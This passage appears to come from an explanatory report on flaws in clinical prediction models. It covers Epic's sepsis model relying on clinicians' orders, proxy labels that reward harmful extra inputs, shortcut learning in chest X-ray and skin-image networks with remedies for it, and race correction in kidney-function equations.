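| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
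| Only before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on predictions made before staff had acted. Its AUROC was 0.61 for predictions made before staff ordered fluids and 0.53 for those made before they ordered a blood culture. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model.

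The evidence that the Epic model was simply reproducing doctors' decisions is weaker than the table suggests. Predictions made earlier in a stay are harder for any model, because less has happened. The researchers therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model's fall was more than half as large as the Epic model's, even though it did not use orders.

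The scoring method may account for some of the rest. It uses each patient's highest score, and a patient treated two hours after arrival has only about six scores, while one who never develops sepsis may have hundreds. When Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data, the Epic model still performed worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, though the gap was smaller when more data were available. They say the model's use of antibiotics as an input is a likely cause, but not a proven one.

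Successful alerts probably don't explain much of the model's poor performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues had raised the possibility that the results were poor because staff responded to alerts and prevented some of the predicted sepsis. But the 2021 evaluation excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff, and its AUROC was similar to the one in the second row of the table.

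### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that it began the work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan evaluation appeared, and that it switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first model. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in internal validation.

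In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the site. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

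This is good evidence that the new model depends much less on doctors having already acted. The reduction can't be credited to the choice of inputs alone, because Epic also changed the label and the model type, and the hospitals did their own tuning. By August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

The new system still depends in part on what staff do. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because these early scores vary too much. A patient who develops sepsis in that hour without a blood count gets no usable warning. This applied to 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, so the AUROCs cover only patients the model could score. How many patients it can score depends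 on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test.

The label also still depends on clinicians suspecting sepsis. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ failure. The label therefore misses untreated cases, and an alert could create a case by prompting a doctor to order both the culture and the antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model replaced the old one, which makes this less of a worry.

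*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Seven hours could be an overestimate, because people reading a vignette for a sepsis study may think of sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. But even a model that correctly predicts the label two hours ahead could be too late to change treatment.

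The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the new model at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran silently so that its alerts could not influence care. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86. Assessing predictions hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an average AUROC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

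The gap arises partly because the usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, which excludes earlier false alarms, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Stays for this second group were typically under five hours in this study. Wong and colleagues got better hourly results (0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours), perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model and the Boston hospitals had not. Neither study measured whether the new model saved lives.

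### When an extra input makes a model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers often include every input they have because they expect an uninformative one to do little harm and an informative one to help, but with a proxy label that reasoning can fail.

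Imagine two patients, Ana and Ben, whose records list the same two chronic conditions. Ana lives next to a clinic and sees a doctor every month, while Ben lives two bus rides away and goes once a year. A condition enters the record only if someone diagnoses it, so Ben probably has more undiagnosed illness than Ana. Ana will still cost her insurer more next year because she uses more care. The invented figures below also express need in dollars, as the cost of the care each patient should get.

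| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cost next year (the proxy) | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Need (the true outcome) | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| Prediction from recorded illness | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Prediction from recorded illness and access to care | $12,000 | $8,000 |

Adding access to care as an input makes the cost predictions perfect. But the gap between predicted cost and need grows from $1,000 to $3,000 for both patients, and Ben now ranks below Ana although he is sicker.

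Recorded illness is a collider because real illness and access to care both add diagnoses to the record. Among people with the same record, those with worse access tend to be sicker. The paper's original example is about policing. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again.

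For the general result, let Y\* be the true outcome and Y the proxy, as before. Let *f* = E[Y | *x*] be the best prediction of the proxy from inputs *x*, and *g* = E[Y | *x*, *z*] the best prediction after adding *z*. The change in average squared error on the true outcome is

E[(*g* − Y\*)²] − E[(*f* − Y\*)²] = E[Var(Y | *x*)] − E[Var(Y | *x*, *z*)] − 2E[Cov(*g*, Y\* | *x*)].

The first two terms on the right give the reduction in squared error on the proxy, which is never negative. The covariance measures whether, among patients with the same *x*, the new predictions are higher for those with higher true outcomes. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding *z* can't reduce the squared error on the true outcome, and increases it whenever the predictions change. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the example gives 4 − 0 − 2 × (−2) = 8, which matches the rise in squared error from 1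 to 9.

When *z* is a single variable and *g* changes linearly with it, this leads to a sign condition. Developers should leave *z* out if, among patients with the same *x*, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the proxy.

The condition guarantees that leaving *z* out is better, but an input that fails it can still make predictions worse. Suppose Ana's need were $10,500 and Ben's $9,500, so that access to care correctly indicated who had the greater need. Including access would still raise the error for each patient from $500 to $1,500, because the model would overstate the difference in their needs. Including it would improve the predictions only if Ana's need exceeded Ben's by more than $2,000, half the gap in their costs.

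If the proxy label is the true outcome plus independent random noise, more inputs generally help, as developers usually assume. The problem arises when the label's errors are related to the inputs, as they are when people with poor access to care have lower healthcare costs.

### The health experiment

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study of the care management algorithm. One model used 150 inputs, covering current health, past costs and demographic facts including race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then checked how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

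The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size tested. Both models had the same flawed label, so the improvement came entirely from withholding information that helped to predict that label. This approach is useful for developers who lack a better label.

To protect patients' privacy, the released dataset contains synthetic values that approximate the relationships in the original records, so the result could be somewhat different in the real ones. The experiment also removed 22 inputs together, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from removing past costs or demographic facts. Because the measure of need counted only diagnosed disease, the test may understate how much the smaller model helped people like Ben.

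### Removing these inputs or keeping them

The sepsis model and the cost model illustrate different reasons for removing an input. Past costs can mislead because, among patients with the same recorded illness, high spending may reflect good access to care more than great need. Of two patients with identical vital signs, the one whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics is probably more likely to have sepsis, so the sign condition would usually give no reason to drop the antibiotic order. The reason to drop it is that the information comes too late to help the doctor who placed the order.

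Whether to keep such an input depends on who will use the prediction. A hospital manager forecasting how many intensive care beds the wards will need tomorrow should probably include every order, because orders reflect doctors' suspicions, which are informative and unknown to the manager. A specialist team that covers several wards might benefit for the same reason. But an alert triggered by an antibiotic order doesn't help a doctor decide whether to start antibiotics.

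These variables reflect clinical judgement, which can be lost if they are removed. Doctors notice that a patient is confused or in pain, and the decision to order a test may be the only trace of this in the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart attack model overestimated the risk of many untested patients because their doctors had information it lacked. But that judgement is a poor input for a model meant to check doctors' decisions, because a patient whom the doctor has wrongly dismissed will have few orders and so a low risk score.

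In the sepsis study, leaving out orders reduced performance only slightly. For predictions made up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria, the comparison model without orders had an AUROC of 0.60 and the Epic model had 0.62. Both models are weak, so this is little evidence of how much performance a good model would lose without orders.

For proxies like cost, the main obstacle is that developers usually can't check the sign condition. They can calculate how *z* relates to the proxy, but they would need data on the true outcome to calculate how *z* relates to it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of patients, too few to train a model but enough to compare models with and without the input. For sepsis, this could mean having doctors review a few hundred charts.

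Where nobody can measure the true outcome, they suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions. They did this for criminal offending, using the records of 25,918 people arrested in one US county. The model without location did better if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history, while the model with location did better if they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Such a simulation shows how much the choice of inputs depends on the assumption, though not which assumption is true.

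Deleting a column may also leave some of its information in the data. If developers remove the record of lactate orders but keep the lactate results, each result still shows that someone ordered the test. Nurses take vital signs more often from patients who worry them, so the number or timing of readings can indicate that worry. The 128 health inputs in the cost experiment must also carry some information about access to care, because a diagnosis requires a visit. Developers can check whether a deleted input is still recoverable by training a second model to predict it from the remaining ones. If the predictions are accurate, the first model can probably reconstruct the input too.

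Hospitals could reduce some of this problem by changing how they collect data. If staff measure lactate in every patient on arrival, the existence of a result no longer depends on whether anyone suspected a problem, and only its value can inform the model. However, a great many of these blood tests would be unnecessary. Without adding tests, developers can think carefully about the period from which a model learns, as Kamran and colleagues recommend, because data from after treatment began may lead the model to rely on the treatment.

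## Shortcuts in medical images

A chest X-ray reflects how a hospital took the picture as well as what is in the patient's lungs. Scanners differ in contrast and sharpness, technicians place metal letters in a corner to mark left and right, and a patient who has already had treatment may have a tube in the chest. Developers can delete a column they distrust from a health record, but in an image these cues are mixed in with the signs of disease, and a neural network trained on the pixels receives all of them.

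Some of these cues become shortcuts. They predict the label in the training images and the model uses them, but they stop predicting it reliably when conditions change. Shortcuts are therefore a problem of uncontrolled inputs and can occur even when the labels are correct.

### How a shortcut forms

Cross-entropy is a common loss function for neural networks. For each image it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and training minimises the average over the training images.

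Suppose a hospital uses one scanner mostly for sick patients and another mostly for healthy ones, so the scanner predicts the diagnosis correctly in 95% of the training images. A network that predicts from the scanner alone, with 95% confidence, has a loss of 0.05 when it is right and 3.0 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.0, or about 0.20. A second network uses faint signs of the disease and assigns 75% probability to the correct diagnosis on every image, so its average loss is 0.29. Training therefore favours the first network, even though the second is right about every patient.

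Shortcuts also tend to be easier to learn than signs of disease. A metal letter is bright and looks similar in every image, while pneumonia can be a faint shadow almost anywhere in the lungs. Once a network predicts most labels correctly from the shortcut, few errors remain to make it learn the signs of disease. Held-out data from the same source won't reveal the problem, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

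### Hospitals, drains, ink and COVID-19

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking images by hospital alone, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of the NIH's, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test images.

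A neural network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai images and 0.733 among NIH images. Much of its success on the combined images therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two sites. The metal letters helped, but in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

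The shortcut inflated the combined score, but this comparison doesn't show that it made the network worse elsewhere. In Indiana the combined network scored 0.815, higher than the networks trained on NIH images alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai images alone (0.756), although these figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

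| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the network scored on images from those hospitals. When the rates differed, it scored lower on images from Indiana than when they were equal. The individual Indiana scores have wide margins of error, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

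A model trained and used in a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

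Chest drains are a more dangerous shortcut. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network was worse at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

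The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't by itself prove that the network was detecting drains, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It found that a model's confidence that a pneumothorax was present was consistently higher when the image contained a drain, even in patients who had no pneumothorax.

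In dermatology, surgeons may outline a suspicious mole in ink before removing it, so ink can accompany melanoma in the training images and become a cue for it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign moles. The network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, fell significantly. Such errors could lead to unnecessary surgery.

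Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took images of infected patients from one source and comparison images from another. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers drew their comparison images from a database of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A network could do well by telling adults from small children. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined a widely used dataset in which nearly all the positive cases came from a single source. According to the summary of their study by Müller and Berens (2026) in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the networks relied on side markers, annotations and patterns at the image border. The networks could also use several of these cues at once, so removing one left the others available.

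All of these results come from stored images, and none of the studies followed patients whom a shortcut had harmed.

### A link built on purpose

In ordinary data, a cue and a disease appear together only some of the time, which makes it hard to tell how much a network depends on the cue. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made the cue match the diagnosis in every training image. They took 433 images from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, and trained a network to distinguish images of enlarged hearts from normal ones. Every training image of an enlarged heart was an AP view, in which the beam enters from the front of the body, and every normal one was a PA view, in which it enters from the back.

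The researchers created this link by choosing which images to include, without altering any image or label. The link does not exist in this form in PadChest as a whole.

The network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same link between heart size and view. On 53 test images that reversed the link, with enlarged hearts in PA view and normal images in AP view, accuracy fell to 39.6%. The loss had decreased normally throughout training, so the developers would have seen no sign of the problem in the training process.

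A network that used the view alone would have misclassified nearly all of those 53 images, so this one probably used some signs of disease too. The heart also appears larger on an AP image because it is farther from the detector, so even a network that relied on heart size could confuse the two groups. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment only as a motivating example. It is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, because it used so few images and a stronger link than most hospitals would produce.

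### Information in a model and information it uses

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the internal representation, and calculates its prediction from them. Researchers can test whether the representation contains a cue by training a small second model, called a probe, to predict the cue from those numbers. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting shortcuts, notes that probes can often recover sensitive attributes, such as a patient's sex, even when nobody trained the network to predict them.

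A successful probe shows only that the information is available. The final prediction may not depend on it, just as a doctor can notice a patient's tattoo without letting it affect the diagnosis. The most direct test of reliance is to change only the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

Using everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues added a small patch to every picture of a car during part of a network's training, then added the same patch to test photographs of other things. The patch changed 33.5% of the predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never trained on it. They then continued training with a small set of counterexamples, half of them patched pictures of things other than cars, and the share of predictions that changed fell to about 10%. Training on the same pictures without the patch reduced it much less, so the improvement came mostly from breaking the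 link between the patch and cars, not just from extra training. This worked because the researchers knew which cue to look for.

In medicine, the equivalent would be to digitally erase a drain or metal letter from an X-ray. But nobody can edit a patient's age out of an image without also altering the signs of disease, since age affects the bones, heart and lungs. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*.

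A network trained to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, also contained some information about age. A probe that predicted age from the network's representation was wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the same age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion network's error rates also differed between younger and older patients, but these results don't show that the age information caused the difference.

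To test whether a network uses age as a shortcut, Brown and colleagues added a second output that predicts age, with a multiplier that controls how strongly that output influences the shared part of the network. A positive multiplier adds information about age to the representation, and a negative one removes it. They trained 125 versions with different multipliers. If the gap in error rates between ages grows with the amount of age information, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

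In the original data, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average, and age information had a weak (0.22) but statistically significant correlation with the gap. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers dropped patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, and no significant correlation remained when they balanced the ages. The comparison between these last two datasets is the most informative because it includes versions with about the same amount of age information, for which a probe would have given the same result. Among these, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

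The test can also suggest that a performance gap is not due to a shortcut. In a skin disease model, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and the model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Yet changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on the gap (correlation 0.18, P = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the cause. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the correlation was only slightly larger in the original effusion data, which they treat as a case of shortcut learning.

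Other methods look for cues that people may not notice. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare three networks: one suspected of using a shortcut, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. For each network, they rank the regions of the image by how much they affect the output. If the suspect network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the suspect network may be using sex, and the regions responsible for the similarity show where in the image it may be doing so. This evidence is correlational, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

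Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simpler search that doesn't require suspecting a particular attribute in advance. They grouped pneumothorax images by the model's internal representations of them and compared the groups' error rates. Only 17% of images in the high-error group had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a radiologist looking at both groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The same method failed to separate the important subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

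Testing at other hospitals catches local shortcuts, such as the style of metal letters, but can miss those that come from standard medical practice. As Zech and colleagues point out, a pneumothorax model that detects drains may do well at many hospitals, because they all use drains, and still fail patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that breaking results down by recorded facts, such as age or sex, can't detect failures caused by differences in the image signal that aren't in clinical records.

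### Four remedies

The remedies are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose 1,000 training X-rays show 500 men, 475 of them with an effusion, and 500 women, 25 of them with one. Guessing the label from sex alone would be correct for 95% of these X-rays.

To rebalance the training data, developers sample from the four groups so that each appears equally often. Here, they use each image from the two small groups about 19 times as often as each image from the two large ones. Sex then no longer predicts effusion, so the network gains nothing by using it. But the small groups still contain only 50 different images, which the network might memorise.

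Training for the worst-performing group changes the objective instead. The usual version, group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the network settings θ that solve

min over θ of max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

During training, the algorithm calculates the loss in each group, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and updates the network using the weighted total. In the scanner example, the first network's loss was 3.0 in its worst group, while the second network's was 0.29 in every group, so this objective would favour the second network, which uses signs of disease.

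Adversarial removal tries to delete the cue from the representation. One output predicts the disease and another, the adversary, predicts the cue. The adversary learns to predict the cue as well as it can, while the shared part of the network is trained to minimise

loss for the disease − λ × loss for the cue.

The minus sign rewards the shared part for making the adversary fail, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to diagnosing the disease. If training succeeds, effusion can still be predicted from the representation, but sex no longer can.

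Feature disentanglement keeps the cue but stores it separately. The network splits its representation into two parts, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and predicts the disease from the first and the cue from the second. Training minimises

average loss for the two predictions + λ × dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂.

The diagnosis uses only *z*₁. Researchers measure the dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂ in several ways. Distance correlation compares the distances between pairs of patients in *z*₁ with their distances in *z*₂, and is zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information measures how much information one part gives about the other, and estimating it requires an additional neural network.

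All four methods, as described here, require developers to name the cue in advance and record it for the training images.

### How well the remedies work

Müller and Berens compared three of these remedies, leaving out worst-group training. One task was to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, with sex as the cue. They selected training images so that sex and effusion went together 95% of the time, as in the example above. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on a set with the link reversed, where a network that relies on sex should do badly. A second task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with a distortion they added as the cue.

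The table also shows how often a probe could identify a patient's sex from the part of the representation used for diagnosis. If that part contained no information about sex, the probe would be right about 50% of the time.

| Method | AUROC, ordinary X-rays | AUROC, X-rays with link reversed | Sex identified by probe | AUROC, eye scans with link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
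| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |

Without a remedy, the X-ray network did slightly worse than chance when the link reversed. Rebalancing alone fixed most of this. Müller and Berens conclude that the best approach combines rebalancing with disentanglement, but on X-rays the combination scored 0.85 and rebalancing alone scored 0.84, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The evidence for adding disentanglement comes mainly from the eye scans, where the cue was artificial.

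Rebalancing also left considerable information about sex in the representation, although performance held up when the link reversed. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that a model can encode a cue without relying on it much.

Distance correlation alone barely helped on the X-rays, probably because the two parts of the objective conflict. When sex and effusion go together 95% of the time, a *z*₁ that predicts effusion well and a *z*₂ that predicts sex well can't be independent. Rebalancing removes the conflict by making sex and effusion unrelated in the training images. Mutual information worked without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. Maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of dependence, did poorly, scoring 0.74 on ordinary X-rays, which is worse than using no remedy.

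How much these methods help depends on how strongly the cue is linked to the disease. For the eye scans, they clearly helped only when the cue and the disease went together about 90% of the time or more, while for the X-rays some methods helped at 70% to 85%. Each experiment also had only one known cue. A real dataset may have several, and a network that can no longer use one can switch to another, as the COVID-19 networks did. Achara and colleagues add that such gains don't necessarily last when a model meets a real change of conditions, such as a new hospital.

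### When the cue carries clinical information

The main objection to these remedies is that removing a cue can also remove information that doctors need. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Brown and colleagues warn that a model forced to ignore such attributes may perform worse.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients over 70 and 2% of those under 40, and a certain shadow on an X-ray is five times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, an older patient with the shadow has about a 56% chance of having the disease, and a younger one about 9%. A network whose representation contains nothing about age must give both patients the same probability, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Removing information about age may also remove signs of disease that become more common with age.

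Making a model fairer sometimes reduces its accuracy. With the original effusion data, versions with less age information were slightly fairer across ages but less accurate overall. Brown and colleagues also found that a model that detects enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, and some versions of it were fairer than the original without being less accurate. They therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

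The objection is much weaker for ink on the skin or the style of a metal letter, since neither is part of the disease. Portable scanners are harder to classify. Hospitals use them for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a portable image does indicate a higher risk of pneumonia. But the doctor usually already knows that the patient is too ill to move. If she combines that knowledge with a score that also reflects it, she counts the same fact twice. Removing the cue makes sense for a doctor who wants to know what the lungs look like, even though the cue is informative.

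### Shortcuts in foundation models

Many developers now adapt a foundation model to a medical task instead of training a network from scratch. The foundation model's large and varied training data could weaken shortcuts, because a cue that predicts disease at one hospital may not do so at another. But Müller and Berens note that merging data from many hospitals can also create strong links between hospital and disease, as it did for Zech and colleagues. DeGrave and colleagues found that carefully selecting images to avoid such links could improve performance on new data, even when it made the dataset smaller.

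There is direct evidence that some foundation models have the drain problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes work by Sourget and colleagues on several CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with text. Without any further training, the models detected pneumothorax better when the image contained a drain, a pattern similar to that in the older networks. All of the models were also poorly calibrated. The same paper cites Boland and colleagues, who compared network designs across four large X-ray collections and found none that was consistently robust when the data changed. They attribute the failures mainly to the datasets.

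It is unclear how common such shortcuts are in newer models, because few researchers run the tests that would find them. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images, from searches up to August 2026. They could confirm that 173 (24.5%) had tested the model on independent external data, and only 10 reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. Even the studies with external tests could have missed a model's reliance on drains unless someone had marked which images contained one, as a radiologist did by hand for the NIH test set.

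## Race as an input variable

Developers put race into clinical equations on purpose, whereas X-ray models came to rely on metal letters and chest drains unintentionally. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight — Reconsidering the Use of Race Correction in Clinical Algorithms* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), researchers usually fitted a regression to patient records, found that race correlated with the outcome, and kept it as a predictor. Some did not explain the correlation. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons included race in its surgical risk calculators while acknowledging that it did not know the mechanism. For a low-risk patient having a coronary bypass, changing the race entered from White to Black raised the predicted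 risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%.

A patient's recorded race can stand for several things at once. It is loosely related to ancestry, although there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. It is also related to living conditions, such as polluted air and chronic stress, and to access to care. Finally, it can be related to errors in the data, for example if clinics record one group's medical history less completely. A regression combines all of these into a single coefficient.

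Whether the race coefficient helps patients depends mostly on whether the label is the clinical outcome of interest or a proxy, and on whether race predicts the disease or an error in measuring it. Including race can correct an error that it predicts in another input, but if the error is in the label, including race helps the model reproduce it.

### One patient's kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For a man whose creatinine *c* is above 0.9 mg/dL, the widely used CKD-EPI equation of 2009 is

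eGFR = 141 × (*c*/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if he is Black.

In 2021, researchers refitted the equation without race, which changed the other numbers too:

eGFR = 142 × (*c*/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age).

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20. The table applies both equations to 50-year-old men.

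| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, Black | 2009 equation, not Black | 2021 equation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| 3.6 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

A Black man with a creatinine of 3.6 qualifies under the new equation, but under the old one he would have had to wait until it reached about 3.83. If his eGFR on the new scale falls by 2 points a year, the old equation would have delayed him by roughly ten months.

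The new equation also disqualifies some patients who used to qualify. The refitted equation's results fall between the two old ones, so the creatinine level at which a 50-year-old man qualifies is now 3.56 regardless of race, down from 3.83 for Black men and up from 3.39 for other men. A 50-year-old White man with a creatinine of 3.5 therefore no longer qualifies.

The label here is sound because researchers fitted the equations to directly measured GFR. Race was included to predict how much creatinine people have in their blood at a given level of kidney function, not to predict kidney disease, so it corrected an error in the marker. The developers said that Black people release more creatinine because they are more muscular on average, but Vyas and colleagues cite analyses that cast doubt on this. Whatever the cause, the correction applied a group average to every individual, including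 patients with one Black and one White parent, for whom the guidelines gave no advice.

A better marker than creatinine would remove the need for the race correction. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, cite work by Hsu and others in which race added nothing to equations based on cystatin, another blood marker. That work also found that many creatinine equations without race misclassified more patients than those that included it. Dropping race while keeping creatinine therefore reduces accuracy. The task force that recommended the 2021 equation judged that it performed acceptably and did not affect any one group disproportionately. Yu and colleagues describe this as a balance between performance and equity, so the decision is a value judgement as well as a statistical one.

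A lower eGFR can help or harm a patient. It can qualify a patient for a transplant sooner, but it can also rule someone out as a kidney donor, reduce a chemotherapy dose, or stop a doctor from prescribing metformin, a diabetes drug with well-established benefits. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that race-adjusted eGFR helped narrow the racial gap in metformin use.

### Giving waiting time back

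In June 2022, the network that runs US organ allocation required transplant programmes to use race-neutral equations for new registrations. A further rule required centres to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list, whom the old equation might have delayed.

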